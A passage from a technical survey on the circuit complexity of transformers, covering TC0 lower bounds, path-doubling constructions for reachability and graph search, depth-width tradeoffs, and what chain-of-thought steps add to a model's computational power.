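We learn little about depth from the two proved exclusions. For problems beyond P, as Liu and colleagues note, the main obstacle is the exponential amount of computation, whether or not it is serial. Neither a polynomial-time program nor a language model with a polynomial-length chain of thought can play perfect *n*-by-*n* chess. The exclusions that concern depth, from AND/OR trees to two-player reachability, have not been proved.

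The two proofs also apply only to uniform circuits. That is enough for log-precision transformers, but much less is known about non-uniform circuits. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* (Nag, 2026) proves that circuits with only two levels of threshold gates need nearly *n*³ wires to compute a function that may take exponential time even with an instant solver for NP problems. But to show that a function is outside TC0, a proof would have to rule out circuits of every polynomial size at every fixed depth.

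### Does each move need its own level?

Minimax to *k* moves fits in *k* circuit levels, but AC0 circuits, which have no majority gates, cannot always do it in fewer. Sipser proved in 1983 that some *k*-level AND/OR trees have no polynomial-size circuits with *k* − 1 levels, and Håstad raised the bound to exponential size in 1986. These trees have *n* leaves and roughly *n*^(1/*k*) branches at each node, much like a game with many legal moves. Hard-attention transformers are in AC0, and each of their layers adds a fixed number of circuit levels, so on large enough trees they need a number of layers proportional to the number of moves they look ahead.

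The proof fixes most of the leaves at random. A single 1 settles an OR gate and a single 0 settles an AND gate, so most gates with many inputs become constant and the rest depend on few leaves. A small AND of ORs can then be rewritten as a small OR of ANDs, which merges with the OR gates above it, and the circuit loses a level. Håstad chose how to randomize the values so that the game tree also loses only one level and stays hard. After enough repetitions, a circuit that is too shallow has no levels left, while the tree still has some.

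Majority gates survive this treatment. Suppose a majority gate has 10,001 inputs and 9,000 of them receive random values. About 4,500 of those will be 1s, typically within 50 or so, so the 1,001 free inputs still decide the result. The gate that remains is a threshold gate with fewer inputs, but it is no simpler in kind.

The conclusion itself fails for threshold circuits, at least at slightly larger sizes. Allender proved in 1989 that three levels of majority gates can compute any function in AC0 with *n*^(polylog *n*) gates, a little more than polynomial. Three levels are therefore enough for any fixed number of alternating moves, although the gate count is enormous at practical values of *n*. Razborov and Rudich later found a general obstacle to proving lower bounds for TC0. The class probably contains functions that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones, but most known proof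 methods would provide a test that could if they worked against TC0.

Unconditional lower bounds are known for circuits that may not use negation. A monotone threshold circuit has no NOT gates and no negative weights, so changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change its output from 1 to 0. Håstad and Goldmann, building on work by Yao, proved that for every *t* some *t*-level AND/OR tree requires exp(*n*^Ω(1/*t*)) gates in any monotone threshold circuit with *t* − 1 levels. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026), in *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, applied such results to trees of school topics, where a student masters a topic after mastering all, any or most of its prerequisites. The bound also holds for trees of three-input majorities, because fixing one input at 0 turns a majority gate into AND of the other two, and fixing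 it at 1 turns the gate into OR.

Minimax is monotone too, since changing a leaf from a loss to a win for White never makes White's result worse. A network that only added up evidence for White, with no negative weights, would need one level per move on the hardest trees. But transformers have negative weights, and Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar point out that general threshold circuits can evaluate the same trees with far fewer levels. It remains open whether any constant depth is enough to evaluate balanced majority trees of growing depth.

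Their experiments used trees far too small for this question to matter. A four-layer transformer trained on three-level trees with 27 leaves predicted the root correctly 79.7% of the time, while a model given only the number of 1s scored 80.0%. When they also trained the transformer on the values of intermediate nodes, it became nearly perfect on trees of three and four levels.

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the number of layers limits how deep a search tree one pass can resolve, and derives a minimum error rate for deeper trees. It represents backtracking as matching nested brackets. But threshold circuits can match brackets in constant depth by counting how many are open at each point, so the assumption does not follow from fixed-depth transformers being in TC0. The assumption may still hold for trained networks.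 On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, doubling the width of the paper's models at fixed depth changed the best accuracy by less than a percentage point. Those models wrote out their search over many passes, so the result is only indirect evidence about a single pass.

### Width runs out before depth

At 30 legal moves per position, looking three moves ahead means considering 30³ = 27,000 lines. Four moves give 810,000 lines, and seven give about 22 billion. Leela has about 49,000 numbers per stage, so at one number per line it has room for every three-move line but not every four-move line. If each position takes 64 numbers, one per square, there is room for 768 positions, fewer than the 900 two-move lines.

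Depth is less of a constraint than width. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses two transformer layers for each level of a circuit, so 15 layers would be enough for seven moves. Holding one number for each seven-move line would take about 445,000 times Leela's width. These figures apply to exhaustive search and don't limit how far ahead the network can search, because many lines lead to the same position and most moves don't affect a given tactic.

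Chess programs save work through alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a move as soon as one reply refutes it. With 30 legal moves in each position, a seven-move search that always tries the best move first needs only 30⁴ + 30³ − 1 = 836,999 final positions instead of 22 billion. But which branches can be skipped depends on the results of earlier branches, so pruning saves work by adding serial steps. A network that evaluates all its lines in parallel has to identify the promising moves before it has followed them.

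Training can supply that knowledge. A network that kept three candidate moves in each position would have 2,187 lines to search at a depth of seven moves and 19,683 at nine. It could then use a learned evaluation of the final positions instead of searching further. This makes the search less reliable, because the network will miss a combination that begins with a move it has learned to ignore.

### One board and the lookup table

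Theorems about *n*-by-*n* chess imply nothing about any single board size. A family of small circuits could play perfectly on every board up to 100 by 100 and fail only on larger ones without contradicting Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's result. Similarly, a polynomial algorithm might be impractical on an ordinary board, since one that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps would need 8¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, steps there.

A three-level lookup table can play perfectly on an ordinary chessboard, so a bound on depth alone can't rule out perfect play. The table would need a gate for each legal position, and Tromp has estimated that there are about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ of them.

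Chess programs already use such tables for endgames with seven or fewer pieces. Some of these positions take more than 500 moves of perfect play to win, yet a program can look up the first move without working out the rest. The length of a winning line therefore does not determine how much serial computation is needed to find its first move.

No real network is large enough to hold a complete table. Ruoss and colleagues' largest model has 270 million parameters, or about 4.3 billion bits at 16 bits each. At five bits per move, that would hold the best move for fewer than 900 million positions, even if no space were used to identify the positions. Liu and colleagues write in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that a shallow model of a serial problem would need exponentially many weights and an exponentially large training set. A table of patterns, each covering many positions, is much more realistic,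 and a good enough one could imitate long lookahead in the positions that usually arise.

Bounds for a single input size exist for some other problems. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that any circuit deciding the truth of sentences of up to 610 characters in a certain logic needs more than 10¹²⁵ gates. No comparable bound is known for ordinary chess.

### The separations in December 2026

AI systems proved several famous results in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but none appears to settle whether TC0 differs from NC1, L, NL or P. The most closely related is VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow explains that the result has no direct consequence for Boolean circuits because algebraic circuits may be much weaker and the proof offers no technique for handling the full power of ordinary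 computation.

OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 contains a lower bound on the size of Boolean circuits for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all items in a list differ. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the number of gates must grow as *n* times a power of log *n*, where earlier bounds for such problems were only linear. Proving that a problem is outside TC0 by counting gates would require a lower bound that exceeds every polynomial, though only for constant-depth circuits.

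A smaller improvement might be enough to separate TC0 from NC1. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in the 1990s that a threshold circuit for parity needs about *n*^(1+ε) wires, where ε shrinks by a factor of about 2.4 with each added level. Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that TC0 ≠ NC1 would follow if an NC1-complete problem, such as evaluating AND/OR trees, had a bound of this form for every factor above 1. No improvement on 2.4 is known.

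The same autumn also weakened the argument from consensus. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to satisfy Boolean formulas. In response, Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP (*I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). Fortnow remains certain that P and NP differ but does not expect a human or a machine to prove it in his lifetime (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). A proof would have to show, among other things, that every possible set of neural network weights fails on a problem such as finding large groups of mutual friends.

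A proof of P ≠ NP would show that such NP-complete searches are outside TC0. Reachability, evaluating written-out game trees and planning in Markov decision processes are all in P, so the proof would not settle whether they are in TC0.

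## Constructions: how far ahead a few layers can look

Reachability probably lies outside TC0, so no fixed number of layers is likely to solve it on graphs of every size. But a modest number is enough for graphs up to a given size, because path doubling, which joins known paths end to end, can double the distance covered with every extra layer or two.

### Path doubling by hand

In a path with eight edges from A to I, each node has a token that initially holds the name of the next node. In every round, each token looks up the node it currently names and copies the name held there. A's token starts with B, and B's token holds C, so after one round A's token holds C. By then C's token holds E, so A's token holds E after the second round, and after the third it holds I. The last node points to itself, so a pointer that reaches the end stays there.

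| Node | Start (1 step) | Round 1 (2 steps) | Round 2 (4 steps) | Round 3 (8 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | E | I |
| B | C | D | F | I |
| C | D | E | G | I |
| D | E | F | H | I |
| E | F | G | I | I |
| F | G | H | I | I |
| G | H | I | I | I |
| H | I | I | I | I |
| I | I | I | I | I |

Following the pointers one at a time from B takes seven lookups. Doubling takes three rounds of nine parallel lookups, so it does almost four times the work in less than half the time. The difference in time grows quickly with the length of the path, since doubling takes only ten rounds for 1,000 edges and twenty for a million.

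One attention head can carry out a round. Each token uses the name it holds as both its query and its value, and its own name as its key, so it attends to the node it points to and copies that node's pointer.

### Following a chain through a text

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, turned this idea into a theorem about decoders. Their task, *k*-hop retrieval, starts from the last symbol of a string. Each hop finds the previous occurrence of the current symbol and moves to the symbol right after it. In the string *baebcabebdea*, the last symbol is *a* and the previous *a* is followed by *b*, so the first hop gives that *b*. The nearest earlier *b* is followed by *c*, so the second hop gives *c*.

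A decoder with

⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2

layers can solve this task, with one attention head per layer and a vector whose length does not grow with *k* or with the prompt. The first two layers make a single hop from every position at once, and each later layer doubles the reach. A prompt of a million tokens has room for fewer than a million hops, so 21 layers are enough for any chain it could contain.

The method works because attention can connect any two tokens. Message-passing graph neural networks move information only along edges, so their reach grows by one edge per layer. Sanford and colleagues cite a theorem by Loukas that, to decide whether a graph is connected, a narrow network of this kind needs a number of layers that grows at least as fast as roughly the fourth root of the number of edges. A transformer can do this with O(log *D*) layers and a width that grows as a small power of the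 input length, where *D* is the largest distance between two connected nodes.

Sanford and colleagues showed that a narrow transformer cannot manage with far fewer than log *k* layers, assuming a conjecture about massively parallel computation. In massively parallel computation, many machines split the input, and each can hold only a small part of it. In every round, a machine computes any function of its own data and then exchanges messages no larger than its memory. The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture holds that such machines need at least on the order of log *N* rounds to distinguish one ring of *N* nodes from two rings of *N*/2. The two inputs look identical around every node, so a machine has to gather information from far away to tell them apart.

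The machines can simulate an *L*-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to *L*. If a narrow transformer solved *k*-hop retrieval in far fewer than log *k* layers, the machines could simulate it and distinguish the rings too quickly. Narrow means that the number of heads times the width stays below *k*^(1−ε) for some fixed ε. The theorem covers chains whose length grows as a power of the prompt length, up to its square root.

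An unconditional lower bound for plain *k*-hop reasoning seems to be an open problem, according to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025). The paper also observes that chains of relations among only five entities can encode the NC1-complete shuffling problem, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, the number of layers must grow with *k* even for these chains.

Chen and colleagues proved their unconditional theorem for decoders using a task on which a decoder cannot use doubling. The functions come before the query that supplies their second arguments, so a decoder cannot compose two of them in advance. An encoder can first send the query to every token and then double, which is consistent with its needing only about log *L* layers.

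Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, calculated how far doubling could go under a simplified model of attention. The prompt lists the links of a chain as pairs of symbols, in any order, followed by a starting symbol. In the first layer, the second symbol of each pair copies the first. In every later layer, a token collects everything held by earlier tokens with which it shares a symbol. The number of steps *S* that *L* layers can take then satisfies

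2^(*L*−1) − 1 ≤ *S* ≤ (3^(*L*−1) − 1)/2.

The lower figure is also the longest chain that the *k*-hop construction can follow with *L* layers. The upper limit contains powers of three because a token that holds the middle of a chain can pick up the stretches before and after it in the same layer. It is divided by two because only the links ahead of the starting symbol help with the answer. The range is 3 to 4 steps for three layers and 16,383 to about 2.4 million for 15 layers. Where a network falls in the range depends on the order of the pairs, because a decoder's tokens can attend only to earlier ones. A transformer that doesn't follow these rules could exceed the upper limit.

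### Searching all paths at once

In a chain each node has one successor, while reachability allows many. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can still solve it on graphs of *n* nodes if their depth grows as log *n*. Instead of one pointer per node, their construction stores a yes or no for every pair of nodes. Let Bₗ(*i*, *j*) mean that a path of at most 2ˡ edges leads from *i* to *j*. Then

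B₀(i, j) = there is an edge from i to j, or i = j

Cₗ₊₁(i, k, j) = Bₗ(i, k) and Bₗ(k, j)

Bₗ₊₁(i, j) = Cₗ₊₁(i, k, j) holds for some k

Here *k* is a possible midpoint. A path of at most eight edges can be split at a midpoint into two paths of at most four edges each, so a network that has the answers for paths of up to four edges can compute those for up to eight by trying every midpoint at once.

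Each doubling takes two layers. In the first, a token assigned to the triple (*i*, *k*, *j*) attends to the tokens for (*i*, *k*) and (*k*, *j*) and checks that both hold a yes. In the second, the token for (*i*, *j*) averages over all the midpoints and checks whether the result is above zero. The construction needs 17 layers before the doubling starts and one afterwards to read off the answer, so it works whenever

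18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ ≤ *d*,

where *d* is the number of layers. With 32 layers, 14 remain for doubling, which gives seven doublings and graphs of up to 2⁷ = 128 nodes. With 80 layers there are 31 doublings, enough for about 2.1 billion nodes.

Most of the initial layers do no searching. Fifteen of them work out which pair or triple each token represents, so that one set of weights can work for graphs of every size. A network built for a single size could store this information in its position vectors and start doubling much sooner.

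Merrill and Sabharwal proved a similar result for regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one reading. Tracking five objects through a series of shuffles is one such problem. Each symbol acts as a function from the machine's current state to its next state. Neighbouring functions can be combined into one, first for blocks of two symbols, then four, then eight. The construction takes 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers for strings of length *n*. The paper gives limits of 107 symbols for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, but these leave out the rounding in the formula. With rounding, the guaranteed lengths are 64 and 262,144.

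### Choosing a move by looking ahead

A search-free policy must choose a step as well as decide whether a path exists. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied this choice for a network that walks through a directed graph towards a target, writing one node per forward pass. The network follows depth-first search, moving to an unvisited child of the current node or, if there is none, back to the node it came from. Ma and Sojoudi published computer-checked proofs of all their theorems.

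A layer's representation size is its number of heads times its width times its bits of precision. This is roughly the number of bits that one attention layer can deliver to a single token. A one-layer transformer can take even one correct step on every graph of *N* nodes only if its representation size is Ω(*N*²), meaning that it grows at least in proportion to *N*².

The proof uses a communication game like the one for function composition in a single layer. Alice holds *M* bits and sends one message to Bob, who needs one of them. Alice doesn't know which one, so her message has to contain about *M* bits. In the graph version, Alice encodes each bit in the target of an edge, and Bob makes the edge for the bit he needs start at the current node. Bob can then read the bit from the network's correct move, and the attention heads have to carry Alice's message. A dense graph has on the order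 of *N*² edges and can encode that many bits, which gives the bound.

The prompt lists the two ends of an edge as separate tokens. In a single layer, the token for an edge's target contains no information about where the edge starts, so attention from the current node cannot select that node's children.

Two layers remove the problem, with a representation size of only O(*N* log *N*). The first layer copies each token's predecessor, so the target token of every edge also holds the source. In the second layer, one head raises the score of the current node's children and cancels the score of any already visited. Another head uses the steps by which the walk entered and left the current node. Each completed detour contributes one departure and one return, which cancel, so only the node from which the walk first arrived keeps a score. This score is lower than an unvisited child's, so the network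 backtracks only when the current node has no unvisited children.

O(*N* log *N*) is close to the minimum, because a network needs *N* bits to distinguish the 2ᴺ possible sets of visited nodes. The attention layer is narrower, but the weight matrices have on the order of *N*² entries in both cases.

With only two layers, the network moves to an unvisited child without checking where it leads. Ma and Sojoudi proved that, for every *k* ≥ 3, a transformer with *k* layers can first check which children lead to the target within a limited distance, giving it a lookahead of

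1 + 2^(*k*−3) edges.

The first layer copies the ends of each edge. The second collects the nodes within one step of each end, and the next *k* − 3 layers each double that radius. The last layer prioritizes unvisited children whose collected set contains the target. The extra 1 in the formula counts the edge from the current node to the child.

| Layers (*k*) | Doubling layers | Distance searched from each child | Lookahead |
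|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 128 | 129 |
| 32 | 29 | 536,870,912 | 536,870,913 |

The check returns only a yes or no for each child, so the path taken may not be the shortest. Suppose edges lead from *u* to *v*, from *u* to the target and from *v* to the target. With a lookahead of 2, *v* and the target both pass. If the fixed tie-breaking order puts *v* first, the walk goes through *v* and takes two moves instead of one.

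More layers can even make the route longer. If *v* is replaced with a chain of 100 nodes that ends at the target, a three-layer network rejects the chain, because its first node is too far from the target, and moves straight to the target. A ten-layer network accepts both options and may follow the chain, which takes 101 moves. To avoid this, a network would have to compare distances. Ma and Sojoudi analyse a policy that does so, but their construction doesn't implement it. Even this policy can be slow when the target lies beyond its lookahead. With 1,000 reachable nodes and a lookahead of 129, it may need 1,868 moves to reach a target 130 edges away.

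A search for shortest paths can also double the maximum path length it covers at each step, so depth is not the obstacle. The shortest route of up to eight edges between two nodes can be found by adding, for each possible midpoint, the lengths of the shortest routes of up to four edges on either side, and then taking the smallest total.

### The price in width

Path doubling saves time by preparing every possible midpoint in advance, but the network has to store the results. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses *n*² tokens for the pairs of nodes and another *n*³ padding tokens for the triples. For 128 nodes, that is 16,384 tokens of input and about 2.1 million of padding. For 2.1 billion nodes, the padding alone would take about 10²⁸ tokens. A prompt of a million tokens has room for at most 99 nodes, and 32 layers are already enough for that many, so in this construction the number of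 tokens limits the size of the graph long before depth does.

Ma and Sojoudi's construction needs no padding tokens, but its numbers become very long. Each token records the number of ways found so far to reach a node, and every doubling multiplies these counts together. The required precision grows in proportion to 2^(*k*−3) log *N*. For a 100-node graph and a ten-layer transformer, their bound allows for numbers of about 1,800 bits, whereas real networks typically use 16. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this growth by storing only a yes or no for each pair.

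Both constructions also let tokens attend to later tokens, so they do not apply directly to decoders. The *k*-hop construction works in a decoder because each hop goes to an earlier position in the text.

Width also mattered in practice. Tian and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on chains of three steps, and accuracy rose from 11.9% with 128 numbers per token to 72.2% with 256 and 99.6% with 512.

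Can width replace depth altogether? Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*, gave each node one token, which starts with a list of that node's edges. They then asked how wide a transformer of constant depth must be to solve various problems on *n* nodes:

| Problem | Width at constant depth |
|---|---|
| Distinguishing one ring from two | Proportional to *n* is enough, with two layers |
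| Connectivity | *n* times a power of log *n* is enough, with high probability |
| Finding two nodes with edges in both directions | Proportional to *n* is enough, and necessary up to log factors |
| Counting copies of a pattern with *k* nodes | *n*^(2−1/*k*) is enough |
| Checking a route that uses every edge once | Nearly *n*² is necessary, if the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture holds |

In the ring problem, width can substitute for depth. A ring of *n* nodes has only *n* edges, so a token of width *n* can collect the whole graph, and the feed-forward step can then compute the answer. The logarithmic lower bounds therefore depend on width, and they no longer apply once a single token can hold all the edges.

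Extra layers help very little in finding a pair of opposite edges. For transformers with a residual stream, Yehudai and colleagues proved that the product of width, precision, number of heads and number of layers must be at least proportional to *n*. Doubling the number of layers can therefore at best halve the width required. The proof doesn't rely on a conjecture, but it assumes that each token starts with a full row of the edge table. If no node has more than *d* edges, one layer of width O(*d* log *n*) is enough.

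These constant-depth results measure how many times tokens must exchange information, and leave out the serial work inside each token. Yehudai and colleagues allow the feed-forward step to compute any function of a token, so once the graph is in one token, that step can do the whole search. The results therefore do not contradict Merrill and Sabharwal, who show that a transformer of fixed depth stays in TC0 unless its width grows faster than any polynomial. If real feed-forward steps of polynomial width were enough, connectivity would be in TC0, and TC0 would equal L.

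### Why an opponent gets in the way

Doubling works when two stretches of a computation combine into a summary no larger than either of them. For example, two paths that share an endpoint join into one path, and two functions on five states compose into one function on five states. The combining operation must also be associative, so that the grouping doesn't affect the result. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that if *b* layers can combine two items in this way, about *b* log *n* layers can combine *n* of them.

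In a two-player game, the summaries can become much larger. Suppose White moves from *u* to *x*, and Black then chooses between *y* and *z*. White can force play to reach one of the two but can't choose which. This matters if White wins from both, but a table with one entry for each pair of nodes can't record it.

To put this precisely, let F(*T*) be the set of nodes from which White can make sure that the next move leads into a set *T*. Applying F to White's winning positions *r* times gives the positions from which White can force a win in exactly *r* moves. With no opponent,

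F(S ∪ T) = F(S) ∪ F(T),

because a player who can reach some node of the combined set can reach a node of S or a node of T. The values of F on single nodes then determine everything else, and a table of *n*² entries can store the effect of any number of moves. With an opponent, the equation fails, as *y* and *z* show. A table of what White can force in *r* moves may need a row for every set of nodes. For 100 nodes, that is 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰, instead of 10,000 pairs.

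A network can avoid the table by applying F once per round, starting from the positions that White has already won. This takes little width, but each round looks only one move further ahead.

Replacing the opponent with chance causes a similar problem. If a planner's policy is fixed, the probabilities of moving between states form a matrix, and squaring it repeatedly gives the probabilities after two, four and eight steps. But these squares describe only that policy. To find the best policy, a planner has to take a maximum over actions at every step, and the best action depends on the values of later states.

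These obstacles rule out the obvious way of doubling, but nobody has proved that no better one exists. However, as Merrill and Sabharwal note, a log-depth method for graph games or any other P-complete problem would let parallel computers greatly speed up every problem in P. Another P-complete problem is drawing conclusions from rules like "if *a* and *b*, then *c*". When each rule has a single premise, the task is reachability and doubling works, but with two premises a conclusion may depend on many separate chains at once.

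Game trees written out in full are an exception, because logarithmic depth is enough to solve them even with an opponent. If we cut a branch from such a tree, the outcome of the rest depends on at most one missing bit, which is whether White wins that branch. The outcome is either constant or equal to that bit, so two such pieces always combine into another of the same kind. In a graph, where lines of play share positions, the outcome of a piece may depend on many missing bits.

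Even without an opponent, chess would be hard to search this way, because the constructions above all start with a graph whose edges are in the prompt. Moving one piece while the others stay still does fit, since the graph has 64 squares and six doublings cover any route. But in a line of play, each move creates a new position that is not in the input. To double from four moves to eight, a network would already need the four-move continuations of every position that might arise after four moves, and Leela is too narrow to hold even one number for each of those positions.

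## Proofs about intermediate steps, filler tokens and repeated layers

In a two-player game on a graph, the obvious form of path doubling fails, and looking one move further takes at least one more stage of computation. A single forward pass has a fixed number of stages, but a language model can get more by writing tokens before it answers.

Suppose a model with 32 layers follows a chain of pointers and finds the number of the next box only in layer 32. It has no layers left to open that box. If it writes the number as a token, the next pass reads the token in layer 1 and has all 32 layers to continue. A 100-token chain of thought therefore allows up to 101 × 32 = 3,232 layers in series, though the model has only 32 sets of weights.

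Attending to earlier tokens can't replace this step, because layer 12 at a new token reads only what layer 11 produced at the earlier ones. The written token carries little information, though, since a choice from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries less than 16 bits, while a vector of 768 16-bit numbers holds 12,288.

### What a given number of steps can solve

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measured the gain by comparing transformers with Turing machines. A Turing machine is a minimal computer that has a finite set of internal states and reads or writes one cell of a tape at a time. Let CoT(*t*) be the class of problems that transformers can solve if they write *t* tokens before answering an input of length *n*. Then, ignoring log factors in the last line,

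TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t)

CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

where TIME and SPACE are the problems that a Turing machine can solve within that many steps or tape cells, up to a constant factor.

The two upper limits come from simulating the transformer on a Turing machine. Each pass compares the newest token with at most *n* + *t* others, which gives the time limit. The machine can save memory by storing only the written tokens and recomputing everything else, because a single pass needs only O(log *n*) memory.

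For the first line, the transformer has to simulate the Turing machine, and it does so at one token per machine step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which its head moved. The tape itself appears nowhere, so the transformer has to reconstruct the cell it needs:

1. One attention head averages all the recorded moves. Multiplied by the number of steps, this average gives the current position on the tape.
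2. Another head finds the most recent record made at the same position and copies the symbol written there. If the machine has never written to that cell, the cell is blank.
3. The feed-forward step looks up the machine's rule for this state and symbol, and the model writes the next record.

The second step is difficult because the averages have different denominators. Position 6 appears as 6/10 after ten steps and 6/15 after fifteen. Merrill and Sabharwal solved this with a "layer-norm hash". For position *x* after *i* steps, the network forms the vector (*x*/*i*, 1/*i*, −*x*/*i*, −1/*i*) and rescales it to length 1. The rescaling removes *i*, so two of these vectors have a dot product of 1 exactly when their positions match, and attention can find the match. The construction assumes saturated attention and a slightly generalised form of the usual rescaling step.

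A transformer that writes roughly log *n* intermediate tokens gains little from them. The memory limit keeps such transformers within L, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a reasoning problem for which so few steps would help. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that they stay within TC0. For an input of a million tokens, log *n* is about 20, so if each token has two possible values, there are only about a million possible chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and take the answer from the one chain in which every token matches what the transformer would have written.

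Transformers can recognise every regular language if they take a number of intermediate steps proportional to *n*. For example, a transformer can track five objects through a series of shuffles by writing their order after each shuffle. This problem is complete for NC1, so a linear number of steps lets transformers solve problems outside TC0 unless the two classes are equal.

With polynomially many intermediate steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. These include two-player reachability and planning in Markov decision processes, which are P-complete and have no known doubling method. For one-way reachability, Merrill and Sabharwal's proof uses about *n*² steps, because a Turing machine spends extra time moving along its tape during a depth-first search. They suspect that transformers could use fewer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* notes that transformers can simulate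 every Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited.

### Circuits, arithmetic and dynamic programming

Li and colleagues simulated circuits instead of Turing machines, and proved that a constant-depth transformer can evaluate any circuit of *T* gates by writing *T* tokens, one for each gate's output. Each token's position vector stores the type of the next gate and the indices of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, the feed-forward step combines them, and the model writes the result as a 0 or a 1. The circuit can be as deep as it is large, because later steps can read a gate's output from its token without recomputing it. Numbers of constant precision and vectors of O(log *n*) entries are enough. Because the position vectors contain the circuit, each input length needs its own set of them. The result therefore concerns P/poly, the non-uniform version of P, which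 allows a different circuit for each input length.

A chain of thought can solve some games in far fewer tokens than there are lines of play. A game on a graph is equivalent to a circuit of AND and OR gates if play never returns to an earlier position. The chain of thought can work backward from the final positions, writing down who wins from each node. The graph of 50 pairs of nodes contains about 10¹⁵ lines of play but takes only about 100 tokens to solve this way.

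Li and colleagues also trained transformers on random circuits and on shuffles of five objects. A written chain gives a network more training labels as well as more serial steps. To separate the two effects, they included a "hint" condition in which the network learned to predict the same intermediate results but could not read them back. On the shuffles, only networks that read their own steps did well. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the rate for guessing a number from one to five. Reading back the steps also helped on the circuits, especially in networks with few layers.

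Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied chains of thought that resemble ordinary written working. Two of their tasks are evaluating an arithmetic expression and solving a system of linear equations, both modulo a prime. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can solve either task directly at every input size. With written steps, a five-layer transformer of constant width can evaluate the expression by simplifying one operation at a time, and a four-layer transformer can solve the equations by eliminating one variable at a time.

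They extended the result to dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller ones in order and storing their answers. One example is edit distance, the lowest cost of turning one string into another by inserting, deleting and replacing symbols. The cost for two strings depends on the costs for three shorter pairs, so a chain of thought can list the costs from the shortest pair to the longest. A constant-size transformer can write such a chain whenever each subproblem depends on a bounded number of earlier ones and simple functions can identify them.

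When trained, three-layer networks that wrote out their steps were almost perfect on all four of Feng and colleagues' tasks, with the steps taking up to about 500 tokens. Networks of three to five layers that answered directly mostly scored below 60%. The networks that wrote out their steps also did well on expressions with 16 to 18 operators after training on expressions with up to 15.

### How many steps a problem needs

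According to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), these constructions show how many steps are enough, but few results show how many are necessary. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved lower bounds on the number of steps by extending Hahn's method of fixing input bits. Once enough bits are fixed, every number in a hard-attention network depends on at most *c* of the remaining bits. In a network with *L* layers and *H* heads, fixing another *cHLT* bits then fixes all *T* tokens in the chain, including the answer. If *T* grows more slowly than the input length *n*, many input bits remain free, so the answer can't be the parity of the input, which depends on every bit.

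Parity therefore needs a chain whose length grows in proportion to the input, and writing the running parity after every bit achieves this. Amiri and colleagues proved similar bounds for three other problems:

| Problem | Steps needed | Shortest chain they construct |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of *n* bits | Proportional to *n* | Proportional to *n* |
| Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers | Proportional to *n* | Proportional to *n* log *n* |
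| Median of *n* numbers | Proportional to *n* | Proportional to *n* |
| Reachability with *V* nodes and *E* edges | Proportional to *E* log *V* | Proportional to *E* log *V* |

The chain for reachability is a written-out breadth-first search, which visits all nodes one edge from the start, then all nodes two edges away, and so on. For 1,000 nodes and 3,000 edges, *E* log₂ *V* is about 30,000. Small transformers learned to write this search perfectly on random graphs of 5 to 35 nodes, while those that answered directly did no better than chance except on the smallest graphs.

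However, we can infer little about search from the lower bound for reachability. Its proof encodes the parity of a bit string in a graph with two rows of nodes. A path switches rows at every 1, so the row where it ends depends on the parity. Reachability on these graphs is in TC0, so the difficulty comes from the weakness of hard attention. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether transformers with another kind of attention could learn much shorter chains. Their bounds also apply only to the worst case.

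Several short chains cannot always replace one long chain. Mirtaheri and colleagues' theorem on majority votes covers chains of constant length. They studied longer chains in a simplified model, where each step reveals the neighbours of one node. The task is to decide which of two endpoints is connected to a starting node. If the graph consists of two separate paths of length *L*, *L* − 1 steps are enough, but with (*L* − 2)/2 steps or fewer the accuracy is exactly 50%.

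On "bridge graphs", the accuracy stays close to 50% even when the chain is longer than the shortest path. A bridge graph has *d* intersections in a row, and two routes lead from each to the next, one of length *l* and one of length 2*l*. The routes look the same at the intersection, so a search that only moves to neighbouring nodes has to guess, and it covers 1.5*l* on average. For any δ between 0 and 1, Mirtaheri and colleagues proved that

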